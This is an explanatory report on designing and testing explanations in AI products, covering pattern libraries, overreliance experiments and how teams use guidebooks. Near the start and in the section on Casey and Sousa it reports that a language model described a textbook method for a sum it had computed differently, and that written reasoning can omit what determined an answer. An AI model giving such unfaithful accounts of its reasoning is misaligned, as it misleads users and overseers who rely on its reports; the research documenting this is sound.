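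The same year, another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, looked inside an older Claude model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The sum was right and the explanation was plausible, so a user would have had no reason to doubt it. Mathur and Desai's traveller from 2026 was right to wonder whether his assistant had put its reason together afterwards.

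A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced its output, because users can check whether the reason is true. If the assistant recommends a hotel because it has family rooms, the traveller can look up whether it does. Many products therefore show information that users can check for themselves.

Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, an example based on work by Fok and Weld, describes explanations that give people evidence for judging whether an answer is accurate. Sources are the most familiar of these. A link to a forty-page report is poor evidence because hardly anyone will read the whole report, so the team should check that links lead to the supporting paragraph.

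For agents, the closest equivalent is an action log, such as "opened the hotel's site, chose 3 to 5 May, paid €210". The software that carries out the actions should write the log, since a summary written by the model could leave steps out. A log shows what the agent did and in what order, but not why. A user who sees the wrong dates can still act on the mistake without knowing the reason for it.

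Products can also show uncertainty. Microsoft lists explaining a low-confidence decision as a pitfall and suggests communicating the uncertainty instead, in words or numbers. A chatbot's "I'm fairly sure" is hard to use for this because the model generates it the same way as the rest of its answer. A team can run the same question several times and warn the user when the answers disagree, but a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

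### What a design pattern contains

The architect Christopher Alexander introduced design patterns for buildings and towns, and software engineers and interface designers later borrowed the idea. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* describes each pattern by its name, the problem it addresses, its solution and its consequences. The name gives colleagues a short way to refer to the pattern. Designers can use the problem to judge when to consider the pattern, and the consequences, both good and bad, to decide whether to use it.

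One of the paper's own patterns is a form of progressive disclosure, in which an interface shows a little information first and more on request.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Hiding Explanations by Default |
| Problem | Explanations can be complex and unfamiliar, and clinicians don't have time to read one for every case. |
| Solution | Show the AI's result and let the clinician open the explanation, typically when the two disagree. |
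| Consequences | Clinicians save time and have less to take in. An explanation that is easy to read may not need hiding. |

The researchers' example is a tool with a card that pathologists can open to see which parts of a tumour image influenced the result. They argue that when the clinician and the AI agree, the result alone is enough confirmation. This is the weakest part of the pattern, because the two can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the clinician is least likely to open the card when they agree. A team that uses the pattern should consider showing the explanation anyway when the stakes are high or the model is uncertain.

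The pattern also assumes that people find the button, which several Freeletics users didn't. For the loan refusal, hiding the reason would defeat the purpose of the screen, so the lender has to decide what goes in each layer:

1. On the screen: "We refused your application because your income is too low for your level of debt. Under our current rules, we could approve it if your debt payments were no more than 20% of your income." A link to request a review goes directly underneath.
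2. One tap away: the income and debt figures the lender used, where it got them and how to correct them.
3. On a separate page: how the model works, what data it learned from and where it is unreliable.

There is no correct number of layers. A photo app whose suggestions are easy to undo may not need any.

### Three more explanation patterns

**"What if?" explanations.** Microsoft's *Pattern 11G* (2021) is for users who need to know how to change their input to get a particular result. It lets them try other values and see what the system would decide. This works only if the system can calculate how the variables are related, as the lender's can. Microsoft advises designers to let people vary things they can realistically control, actions they took rather than things they failed to do, and the most recent event. The lender would therefore offer a slider for debt payments but not for age.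 The pitfalls include users who can't tell what they may change, and simulations in which repeated changes don't affect the result.

The solution doesn't fit the problem perfectly. Our applicant wants to know what would bring approval, and might spend several minutes moving a slider to find a figure the lender could have calculated in advance. Microsoft mentions that a team can recommend specific input values, and a refused applicant should see that recommendation first. A slider is more useful to someone who is still deciding whether to apply.

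The design studio Projects by IF has a pattern for that earlier moment, *Decision testing*, in which a driver buying car insurance can see how parking in different places would change the price before taking out the policy. In a related pattern, *Understanding and influencing decisions*, the studio warns that people could game a counterfactual explanation by entering false information. The lender can guard against this by checking debts against credit records, but it is harder to prevent in a product that relies on what users report about themselves. The same page gives the example of an insurance quote that would be cheaper if rain were less likely. This explains the price clearly enough, but by Microsoft's advice on control, the chance of rain would be a poor choice for a slider.

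**Example-based explanations.** Microsoft's *Pattern 11F* (2021) suits cases where a full explanation would be too complex, and is often useful for images, audio and video. The designer works with an engineer to define similarity, then shows users a few of the closest cases, with more on request. Microsoft recommends varied examples, so users can see more than one way a case resembles theirs. The main pitfall is a measure of similarity that means nothing to users, such as the score of 42 shared by the lender's two applicants.

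Microsoft lists building trust among the pattern's benefits, but a team should also treat it as a risk. A radiologist who sees three similar scans with confirmed tumours may become more confident in the AI's result for a fourth scan, even if that result is wrong. Convincing examples could therefore increase overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

The **Delayed Prediction** pattern, from the healthcare collection, hides the AI's prediction until doctors have entered a preliminary judgement. Doctors who see the prediction before making up their own minds may look for evidence that confirms it. In one system that uses the pattern, ophthalmologists submit their own assessment of an eye before they see the AI's.

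Of 12 healthcare professionals asked about Delayed Prediction, nine thought it might help novices most. Three pointed out that in an emergency such as suspected sepsis, a high-risk warning should appear immediately. Some users may also find that the pattern slows them down. The lender could use it for staff who review refusals, since a reviewer who has already read "score: 42" isn't assessing the applicant independently, but it would make no sense on the applicant's own screen.

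### How the published libraries compare

Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* has seven patterns under Guideline 11. Two cover the scope of an explanation, which can be local or global. The other five cover its content, which can be properties of the output, input attributes, user behaviours, examples or "what if?" simulations. A designer usually needs one scope pattern and one content pattern. For example, a film recommendation with the line "because you watched..." is a local explanation based on user behaviour. Microsoft lists Netflix as an example of the behaviour pattern.

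The pages are short and practical. Microsoft's *Pattern 11E* (2021), on user behaviours, tells designers to find out which behaviours the system uses and which mattered most for the output. It also warns that a recommendation can be relevant even when the reasoning behind it is invalid, which teams could easily miss. Microsoft's patterns under Guideline 16 are also useful for designers working on agents, as they cover telling users the consequences of an action beforehand and asking them to reconfirm.

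The evidence for the patterns is weaker than the evidence for the guidelines. The page on "what if?" explanations cites two research papers, the page on examples cites two others, and the page on user behaviours cites none. One of the three references for local explanations links to a Microsoft SharePoint site. The papers support the ideas behind the patterns, but the pages don't report any tests of whether designers who use a pattern produce better explanations.

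Microsoft has kept these pages only partly up to date. It created them in May 2021 and last edited them in October 2023, before agents became common in products. Some examples are older, such as Microsoft's *InterpretML* example from July 2020, which lists the attributes behind a prediction that a patient's breast cancer won't return. Microsoft has added labels for generative AI and language models, but the four pattern pages on local explanations, behaviours, examples and "what if?" all carry the same 13 application types and 12 product categories. Filtering by "chatbot" therefore won't help a designer choose between them. The designer has to read the conditions for use, which for "what if?" explanations exclude many chatbots.

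The patterns in Google's PAIR guidebook are closer to guidelines. One is "Explain for understanding, not completeness", which is good advice but could apply to almost any screen. Google's worked examples, such as the plant-identification app, are more helpful to someone starting a design from scratch. A team that wants principles with some of the reasoning behind them may also prefer the guidebook to Microsoft's library.

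Company design systems are more practical. The code library for IBM's Carbon includes an AI label, a small marker that users can select to open an explanation. SAP's Fiori has guidance on revealing explanations in stages within business software. For teams at IBM or SAP, these are probably the first place to look, because the component already matches the product and colleagues have agreed to maintain it.

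| Library | What a designer gets | Basis | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft HAX | Patterns with conditions, pitfalls and product examples | Research references on some pages | Explanation pages last edited in 2023 |
| Google PAIR | Advice and worked examples | Product teams and academic research | Revised since 2021 |
| IBM Carbon and SAP Fiori | Components and rules for one company's products | Use in those products | Maintained with the design system |

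A ready-made component can also make the work seem closer to finished than it is. A developer can add an AI label to the refusal screen in an afternoon, but somebody still has to write the text that appears when the applicant opens it. The lender would do best to follow Microsoft's guidance on when to use a pattern and what its pitfalls are, take the control from its own design system, and base the wording on tests with applicants.

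### How researchers build a library for one field

General libraries leave out much that matters in a particular field, such as a doctor's habit of comparing a patient with similar patients. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* tries to fill that gap for medicine. Its search of 16 journals and conferences for work from 2015 to 2024 found 2,168 papers. The review kept 43 that described an AI interface for health professionals and gave reasons for its design.

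From these, they listed 15 kinds of information that such interfaces show, including predictions, confidence and published research. They then looked for recurring ways to combine and reveal that information, counting a design only if the paper justified it. They found 12 patterns, six for presentation and six for interaction. Many justifications reflected the designers' views rather than users' views, so the researchers interviewed the 12 healthcare professionals for about an hour each and added their comments. The doubts about Delayed Prediction in emergencies, which a designer would have the most trouble guessing, come from these interviews.

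Next, 14 designers tried the patterns in workshops of about two and a half hours. Each brought their own project and had 40 minutes to sketch an interface. Seven used the patterns to look at more options before choosing one, and seven used them to simplify a finished sketch. One designer who simplified a sketch had put all the patient data, predictions and evidence on the screen, then hid some of it after reading the pattern Hiding Explanations by Default and a similar one for technical details.

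The workshops show what designers thought of the patterns and, to some extent, how they use them. No comparison group worked without the patterns, and no clinician used the resulting interfaces. Ten of the 14 participants described their specialisation as research only, so the results may not apply to people who work to release deadlines. The collection also excludes systems for patients, so it is a poor source for screens like the lender's, where the reader is the person affected.

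In *Explainable by Design*, Casey and Sousa (2025) worked with UX designers from an earlier stage. They drew guidelines from the literature, had experts review them, and ran a workshop in which experienced designers sorted interface patterns by what each one explains, why the user needs the explanation and when it appears. They produced five learning cards, 14 guidelines with questions for designers to ask themselves, and a decision tree for choosing patterns.

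The designers sorted patterns such as "Confidence status" and "Before & after comparison" under local explanations, "Dataset explorer" under global ones, and "Source citation" and "Setting expectations" under both. Several of the patterns suit generative products better than anything in the 2021 question guide. The local pattern "Demonstrated thinking" needs a warning, because there is evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer.

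The published table also gives a total of nine local patterns but names only eight. The error is small, but it matters because the decision tree relies on the patterns being sorted correctly. Casey and Sousa don't report a trial of the finished framework, so it isn't known whether designers who follow the tree choose better patterns than those who pick from a list.

### What LINK shows about usable libraries

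The most detailed recent account of designers using a pattern library comes from education. *LINK* (Lyon, Pea and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 27 patterns for learning software, covering things like hints, practice and leaderboards. The library doesn't concern explanations of AI, but the researchers watched designers try to use it and recorded what went wrong.

The researchers collected 873 screenshots from 65 learning platforms, mostly by working through the apps themselves. For each screen, they noted what the learner does, what problem the design seems to address and how it might help, then grouped similar notes. To count as a pattern, a design had to appear on at least three independent platforms. The first version had 41 candidate patterns, which the researchers cut to 27, partly because designers had trouble telling some apart.

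Fourteen designers, five of whom had never designed for education, used the library on a website during a 90-minute session. After a warm-up, they designed an app to teach colour theory to first-year design students. Thirteen used patterns. Those who deliberately drew on the library did so two to ten times, with a median of two. The size of a collection may therefore matter less than whether designers can find the few patterns they need.

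Six designers misunderstood patterns at first. Several found the names and descriptions vague or academic, so they relied on the screenshots and sometimes copied parts unrelated to the pattern. Others ran out of time to read. Lyon and colleagues responded by merging patterns and rewriting descriptions. They conclude that a library needs plain names, a manageable number of patterns and examples with clear reasoning. They haven't yet tested the revised version.

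Explanation libraries could fail in the same ways. The name "Composed PDPs", from the healthcare collection, means little to anyone who doesn't know that a PDP is a partial dependence plot, a chart of how the prediction changes as one input changes. Microsoft's "Map system input attributes to system outputs" is accurate but hard to remember. "Show which details counted" would be easier to use in a meeting. Circling the explanation in a screenshot and noting why it is there would also help designers avoid copying the wrong part.

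The library seems to have been more useful for defending designs than for inventing them. One designer thought they might have reached a similar design without LINK, but found it "really helpful in helping me explain why". This meets a need of the IBM practitioners, who had asked for examples partly so that they could talk to developers and stakeholders. However, citing a published pattern will also help designers win some arguments against engineers whose objections are correct.

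### Common patterns may not work

Researchers usually find patterns by looking for designs that recur, but a design can recur because teams copy successful competitors, reuse components they already have, or include features that look good in a demonstration. Lyon and colleagues state that recurrence doesn't show that a design helps people learn. They also cite a 2006 review by Andy Dearden and Janet Finlay, which found limited evidence that patterns improve design outcomes.

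Sources disagree about showing confidence scores. The healthcare collection includes "Confidence-Enhanced Prediction", which puts the AI's confidence next to its result, and cites systems for screening, diagnosis and treatment planning that do this. The 12 professionals also considered it important, but IBM's practitioners, Apple and Google were wary of showing confidence as a number. Counting the systems that display confidence can't settle the disagreement, because a system can display a score whether or not it is useful.

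Collecting patterns from existing products also leaves out designs that nobody has built. In 2020, few commercial products explained what would change a decision, so a library based on them would have lacked the explanation our applicant needs most. Research papers are a better source of new ideas, but researchers have an interest in presenting their own designs as successful.

AI design tools may make copying easier. Lyon and colleagues point out that these tools can reproduce a familiar interface element without the reasoning that made it appropriate. A designer who asks for an explanation panel will get one, perhaps with a bar chart that shows five points each for income and debt. The panel would resemble those in other lending products, but an applicant who followed it could cut their debts to the average and still be refused.

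## Testing whether an explanation helps users

The lender's chart satisfies Guideline 11 and follows a familiar pattern, but it can mislead an applicant who acts on it. Evaluators checking it against a list of guidelines would probably approve it because it gives a reason. To find the fault, the team has to give the chart to people and see what they do with it.

### Five outcomes to measure

| Outcome | What the team finds out | How it can mislead |
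|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people can apply the explanation to a new case | People often feel they understand when they don't. |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones | A single percentage can hide a rise in overreliance. |
| Task success | Whether they end up with the right decision or result | It can rise because people copy a good AI. |
| Time | How long they take | Fast decisions may be careless ones. |
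| Satisfaction | Whether they like, trust or want the explanation | People can like an explanation that misleads them. |

Improving an explanation on one measure of helpfulness doesn't necessarily improve it on others. In a 2025 study, David Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP charts into short stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases and tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but their agreement with the AI's decisions didn't change.

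### A worked test with 200 decisions

Suppose the company with the expenses tool wants to explain the AI's verdicts to the managers who review claims. Twenty managers each judge 20 old claims whose validity an auditor has already determined. The AI labels each claim valid or invalid, and the manager agrees or disagrees. Ten managers see only the label, and ten also see an explanation. Each group makes 200 decisions, and the AI is right on 160 of them.

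| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 136 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Acceptance | 156 ÷ 200 = 78% | 184 ÷ 200 = 92% |
| Final accuracy | (136 + 20) ÷ 200 = 78% | (152 + 8) ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Overreliance | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% |

In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so final accuracy adds the wrong outputs that managers rejected to the right ones they accepted. (The two figures of 78% match by coincidence.)

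Managers caught 20 of the AI's 40 mistakes without explanations but only eight with them, so the team shouldn't launch. A team that looked only at acceptance and accuracy would miss this problem because both improved. The company could also have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every label without having managers review them.

The gain in accuracy is four decisions out of 200, which could easily be chance. Managers also accepted 12 more of the 40 mistakes, which is harder to dismiss, although the team should check that two or three very trusting managers don't account for most of the increase.

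The explanations prevented 16 wrong rejections but caused 12 wrong acceptances, so they do net harm if a wrong acceptance is more than a third worse than a wrong rejection. Their benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy. They add ten correct decisions for every 100 right outputs and 30 mistakes for every 100 wrong ones. If managers keep accepting right and wrong outputs at the same rates, the benefit disappears once the AI's accuracy falls to 75%. On claims from a new country, where the AI might be right only 70% of the time, the explanations would lower the managers' accuracy from 74.5% to 72.5%.

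It makes sense to change the explanation and test again with different managers. A version that shows the receipt line next to the policy rule would at least give them something to check.

### People like explanations they haven't seen

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested whether following Microsoft's guidelines improves the experience users expect. In a factorial survey, people read short product descriptions in which the researchers vary one or two details. The researchers ran a separate survey for each of the 18 guidelines. Participants read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. They rated both on measures such as trust, control and usefulness, then chose one. Several participants preferred the name "Kelso", but the researchers had assigned the names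 at random, which kept this preference from consistently favoring either version.

Two of the 18 surveys failed. In the other 16, which had 1,043 usable responses, 87% of participants chose the product that followed the guideline. For Guideline 11, the products were spreadsheets that recommended charts, and 64 of 65 people chose the one that offered an explanation. Following the guideline accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of trust and reliability, and 15% of the variation in ratings of performance.

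The description said an explanation was available but didn't show it, so participants gave the product credit for an explanation that hadn't been written. Li and colleagues warn that this could lead to overtrust. The result also means a team can't learn much by asking users whether they would like an explanation, since nearly everyone will say yes.

One of the failed surveys tested Guideline 2, on how well a system works, by changing "designs you will like" to "designs you might like". Of 60 people, 22 couldn't tell the versions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. An evaluator might credit a product for that hedge even if most of its users learn nothing from it.

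The participants were American crowd workers who were more enthusiastic about AI than the general public, and they imagined products rather than using them. The surveys are good evidence about first impressions.

### What experiments found

Early experiments with actual AI advice were less encouraging. In 2020, Samuel Carton and colleagues found that highlighting the basis for a toxicity score didn't help people spot the system's mistakes. In 2021, Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions didn't improve people's decisions, and Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Other early experiments did report better decisions. All of this work used classification models.

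Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 such studies from 27 articles. People who had AI predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who had the predictions alone. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, that smaller difference would be 0.9 percentage points.

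Even this estimate may be too high. The advantage was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, such as those with unclear random assignment or selective reporting. In the soundest studies it was 0.05, which wasn't statistically significant. The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these figures are too uncertain to rank the three types.

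The link between explanations and trust is slightly clearer. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in trust. A team whose goal is appropriate reliance can't judge whether higher trust is a success or a failure until it knows whether the trust was deserved.

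*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, and explanations didn't change that. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and suggested a reason. Only ten of the studies told participants whether their decisions had been correct. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

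The idea is plausible, since a manager who never hears which claims were fraudulent can't learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied the feedback, so another difference between them may explain the pattern.

### Explanations written by language models

Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on 320 people, who each made 20 judgments, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, now an old model, for each judgment. Some saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

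Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, as in the expenses test. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right, which counts somewhat against Berger and colleagues' idea, though 20 cases may be too few to learn from.

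*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The first gain is almost the same as in the expenses test, but here the researchers found no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. Explanations that produce similar overall gains can therefore differ in whether they make people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

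Other recent studies rely on self-reports. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants felt they understood XAI charts better, and trusted them more, when a language model explained them, although a substantial minority gave the same or lower ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations to decide tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on it less. This is a reason to test a version that links to sources, although the evidence may not have made people more careful, since careful people may be more likely to look for it.

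### Are explanations worth building?

Sceptics can point out that the lender's counterfactual explanation would take five weeks to build, for an average gain close to zero. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls it a false assumption that explanations lead users to the right level of trust, because people treat a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. It recommends making users check the AI's output, for example by asking them "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" Simpler alternatives may work just as well. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations didn't significantly improve performance over showing the AI's confidence score.

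An average effect may combine explanations that help with others that do harm. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among those who do. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts who had received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability. They then handed tasks to the AI more often, with better results. Measuring only whether people accept advice would miss this benefit.

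The two sides are also partly talking about different users. Haag's figures are for people who classify cases with an AI's help. The refused phone customer had no AI output to accept or reject, so an average gain of 0.09 in classification accuracy is not a reason to deny the customer an explanation.

For a tool that supports decisions, the sceptics' view is the better starting point. The team should build a simple version of the explanation, compare it with showing the AI's output alone, and drop it if it doesn't help. For people affected by a decision, the law may require the team to provide an explanation, and testing then helps the team find a version that works.

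### How researchers usually evaluate explanations

Published evaluations are a poor model for this kind of test. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) reviewed 53 papers that involved users. About 85% had people evaluate the explanations, but only 28% studied users' needs or circumstances beforehand, and 17% did both. Most of the researchers could therefore learn whether people liked or understood an explanation without knowing whether anyone needed it.

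Evaluations often omit reliance too. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured usefulness and 23 that measured performance, but only two that measured reliance. It defines reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, which doesn't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. This is a serious omission in medicine, where accepting bad advice can mean missing a tumour.

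Few experiments last long enough to show how people respond to explanations once they see them routinely. The typical study in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis had one session of about 30 decisions and no practice. A manager who reads every explanation during a paid session may stop reading them by the second week of regular use.

### A test for a small team

The expenses team could run its test in about a week if it already has claims with known answers.

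1. Write down what would count as failure before seeing any results. For example: "We won't launch if managers accept more wrong labels than they do now."
2. Choose about 20 real cases, including some that the AI got wrong. Use the explanations the system actually produced, without tidying them up.
3. Make two versions that differ only in the explanation, and give them to different people. Someone who has used one version will carry what they learned into the other.
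4. Try both versions on a few colleagues and ask them to describe what they see. In one of Li and colleagues' surveys, only 34% of participants passed a multiple-choice check on the difference between the products, but 97% described it correctly in their own words.
5. Ask everyone for their own answer before showing the AI's, then record their final answer and the time they took.
6. Finish with a new case that tests understanding, and ask about satisfaction last.
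7. Count right and wrong outputs separately, as in the table, and look at each person's results.

The fifth step asks managers for their own answer before they see the AI's. This separates agreement from influence, since a manager who had already reached the AI's answer didn't rely on it. Campagner et al. (2026) applied measures of AI influence to 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found patterns that ordinary reliance measures had missed. Answering first may also make people more careful, so the team should leave this step out if the finished product won't include it.

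A test with ten people per group will detect only large effects. To reliably detect a rise in overreliance from 50% to 60%, the team would need nearly 400 decisions on wrong outputs in each group, or about 100 managers who each judge four wrong outputs. Showing each manager more wrong outputs would reduce the number of managers needed, but managers who see the AI fail half the time will stop trusting it. A small test is therefore better at catching serious harm than at proving a benefit.

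The lender's applicants need a different test, because they have nothing to accept or reject. The team could show a made-up refusal to a dozen people outside the company, giving half of them the chart and half the sentence about the 20% limit, and ask what they would do before applying again. It can then run each plan through the scoring formula. If someone would stop at a debt ratio of 26%, which is still above the limit, the explanation has failed.

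For an agent, the team can plant a mistake in the preview, such as the wrong travel dates, and count how many people stop the booking. The test should also include correct previews, or someone who stops every booking will get a perfect score.

### What to watch after launch

Acceptance rates are easy to put on a dashboard but also easy to misread. The managers in the example reached 92% by missing most of the AI's mistakes. The team would learn more by checking a random sample of accepted outputs each month and counting the wrong ones. It should also check rejected outputs, because an explanation can lead people to reject good advice.

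Other signals need interpretation. If few people open an explanation, the others may not need it or may not have found the button. If review times fall to a few seconds, managers have probably stopped reading. More appeals may be a good sign, because people who understand a decision can see what to contest. Employees who resubmit the same claim unchanged, or applicants who return with a debt ratio of 26%, are clearer evidence that the explanation has failed.

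The lender won't have repayment records for refused applicants, so it can't calculate how often its reviewers wrongly accept a refusal. It can at least have a second reviewer judge a sample of refusals without seeing the score.

The team should rerun the original cases after every model update, because an explanation that helped when the model was 80% accurate can do harm when it is 70% accurate. The team should also send the monthly results to the managers, who otherwise cannot learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

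## Whether product teams use the published resources

The lender and the expenses company are invented examples, and both had guidelines, question lists and patterns from the start. It is hard to find out how many real teams work this way, partly because people mean different things when they say a team "uses" a guideline.

### Five meanings of "used"

The table describes a hypothetical survey of 100 designers of AI products about one pattern library. For simplicity, every designer counted in one row is also counted in all the rows above it.

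| What the designer did | Designers | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of the library | 70 | |
| Consulted it | 40 | 57% |
| Adapted it, for instance by rewriting a pattern for their own product | 20 | 50% |
| Applied it on a project | 15 | 75% |
| Shipped a product in which the result is visible | 5 | 33% |

Seventy percent of designers know the library, but 5% have used it in a shipped product.

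The result also depends on whom the researcher asks. Interviews with only the 40 designers who had consulted the library would find that half of them had adapted it and 38% had applied it, compared with 20% and 15% of all 100 designers. It matters, too, whether the researcher counts designers or teams. If the 100 designers work in 25 teams of four, the 15 who applied the library could belong to as few as four teams (16%) or as many as 15 (60%).

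The remedy depends on where the losses occur. In this example, two thirds of the designers who applied the library have no trace of it in a finished product. Perhaps their managers cut the explanation to meet a deadline. Clearer pattern descriptions wouldn't fix that, though they might help if most designers opened the library once and never went back.

Designers don't always go through every row. They can apply a pattern without adapting it, or follow a guideline they've never heard of. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes a designer whose team first showed the probability for each patient as a percentage. Users found the numbers confusing and responded better to "high", "medium" and "low". The second version matches Google's advice on confidence, but nobody could tell from the screen whether the designer had read that advice or learned the same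 thing from users.

### How practitioners used Google's guidebook

Yildirim and colleagues give the fullest account of a company guideline in use. They interviewed 31 practitioners about Google's People + AI Guidebook. The participants came from 23 product teams at 14 organisations (nine large companies, four start-ups and a non-profit), and 16 of them worked at Google. Most were designers, UX researchers or managers of design or product teams, and their products ranged from medical diagnosis to code completion. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, they described a recent case in which they had used the guidebook, and some shared worksheets, patterns and workshop materials.

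The researchers expected to hear mainly about interface design. Participants did use the guidebook for interface design, but they also talked a lot about their colleagues.

Many participants used the guidebook to teach themselves or others. Seven who were new to AI taught themselves from it, one gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few used its chapters as the outline for an internal course. The guidebook also gave teams a shared vocabulary. One designer valued this because colleagues sometimes used the same term for different things or different terms for the same thing.

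Seven participants cited the guidebook to win support for a design. A product manager said that without principles, a decision about a feature can come down to "everyone's personal preference or opinion". All four UX researchers in the study used the guidebook as a kind of literature review. When one presented interview findings, data scientists asked how far they generalised, and the researcher could answer that the guidebook was consistent with them.

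That answer was useful in the meeting, but it's weaker than it sounds because Google hasn't explained how it tested the guidebook's advice. Agreement with the guidebook gives a recommendation some support, but the data scientists still didn't know whether the product's other users would say the same as those interviewed.

Eleven of the 23 teams had made their own AI design resources and used the guidebook as a benchmark for them. The teams' resources were mostly playbooks, slide decks and document collections, with examples from the team's own field. A design lead also drew on several of Google's patterns when specifying components for a design system.

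In-house versions of Google's guidebook make its influence harder to measure. A developer who adds a component from one of them to a screen is following Google's pattern, perhaps without knowing it, and could truthfully say in a survey that they had never used the guidebook. Several participants also found it hard to make colleagues aware that the in-house versions existed.

Participants who used the guidebook for design often did so in a workshop. A designer of a medical diagnosis product asked each team member to fill in a worksheet about who the product was for and what it would do for them. Their answers differed, so the team had to agree before going further. But most participants who described problems with a product had discovered them in testing or after launch, when changes are expensive. A manager whose team had launched image-classification features without good ways for users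 to give feedback credited the guidebook with getting them "from nowhere to somewhere".

### Why the explainability chapter came up most

Participants referred to the chapter on explainability and trust more than any other, which suggests that explanation is a common problem for people who use the guidebook. However, they used "trust" for several different problems, and one participant compared defining it to asking "what is love?" Some had users who didn't understand what the system could do, others had users who understood this but doubted that the system would work, and a few were dealing with biased or incorrect outputs.

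A good explanation might solve the first problem. It could make the second worse if it showed that the doubts were justified, and the third needs a better model. The demand for explanations as such is therefore lower than the chapter's popularity suggests.

The chapter on collecting and evaluating data came up least. Most participants worked with models that somebody else had trained, and of the 20 who weren't in lead roles, only three had helped collect the initial training data. Participants may have ignored the chapter because they had no say over the data, rather than because the chapter was poor.

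### What the guidebook's users still wanted

Nearly everyone used the patterns and examples, and several participants said these made the rest of the guidebook practical. Their main complaint was that the examples came from the wrong fields, with too many consumer products and too few real cases. The medical designer wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine. Another designer pointed out that good practice can differ even between two products that use language. A voice assistant that is unsure of a request should repeat what it heard, whereas a chatbot should offer several options.

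Most participants had responded by collecting their own examples, sometimes from neighbouring fields. A manager working on personal health devices looked at how home energy products handled automation. Another manager's team drew four versions of a feedback screen. The first had no way to give feedback, the second let users give it but had no explanation, the third added a generic explanation, and the fourth had a better one. A designer can learn more from that series than from a single good example, because it allows them to compare the generic explanation with the better one, and making that improvement is the part that takes skill.

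Participants also wanted help before anyone had chosen a problem to solve. A UX researcher said the guidebook focuses on "optimizing a design you already have". Some teams had made their own aids for this earlier stage. For example, a designer in business analytics and a team of data scientists listed four things AI could do for customers (discover, recommend, predict and automate) and used the list to prepare for a planning workshop.

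Participants often believed the guidebook had improved their products, but six said its effect was hard to measure. They tracked adoption, satisfaction, task completion and similar measures, any of which could rise after a release for reasons unrelated to the guidebook. Higher adoption also isn't an improvement if people accept more of the AI's mistakes, as in the expenses test. One UX researcher wanted to know how others decide what is "good enough" for launch.

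### Who the interviews left out

Yildirim and colleagues' study can't show how many teams use the guidebook, because the researchers recruited only people who had experience with it. The 11 of 23 teams (48%) are therefore a share of teams that already knew the guidebook. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, referrals and social media, and they acknowledge that these people may have been unusually motivated.

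Google's People + AI Research group, which publishes the guidebook, also ran the study. Google Research funded it, and the company's legal department reviewed the manuscript. Two of the authors had helped develop industry guidelines, although they didn't conduct interviews or collect data. Participants, especially Google employees, may have been polite about the guidebook. The researchers saw no difference between use inside and outside Google. This is mildly reassuring, but with groups of 16 and 15 people, they would have noticed only a large difference.

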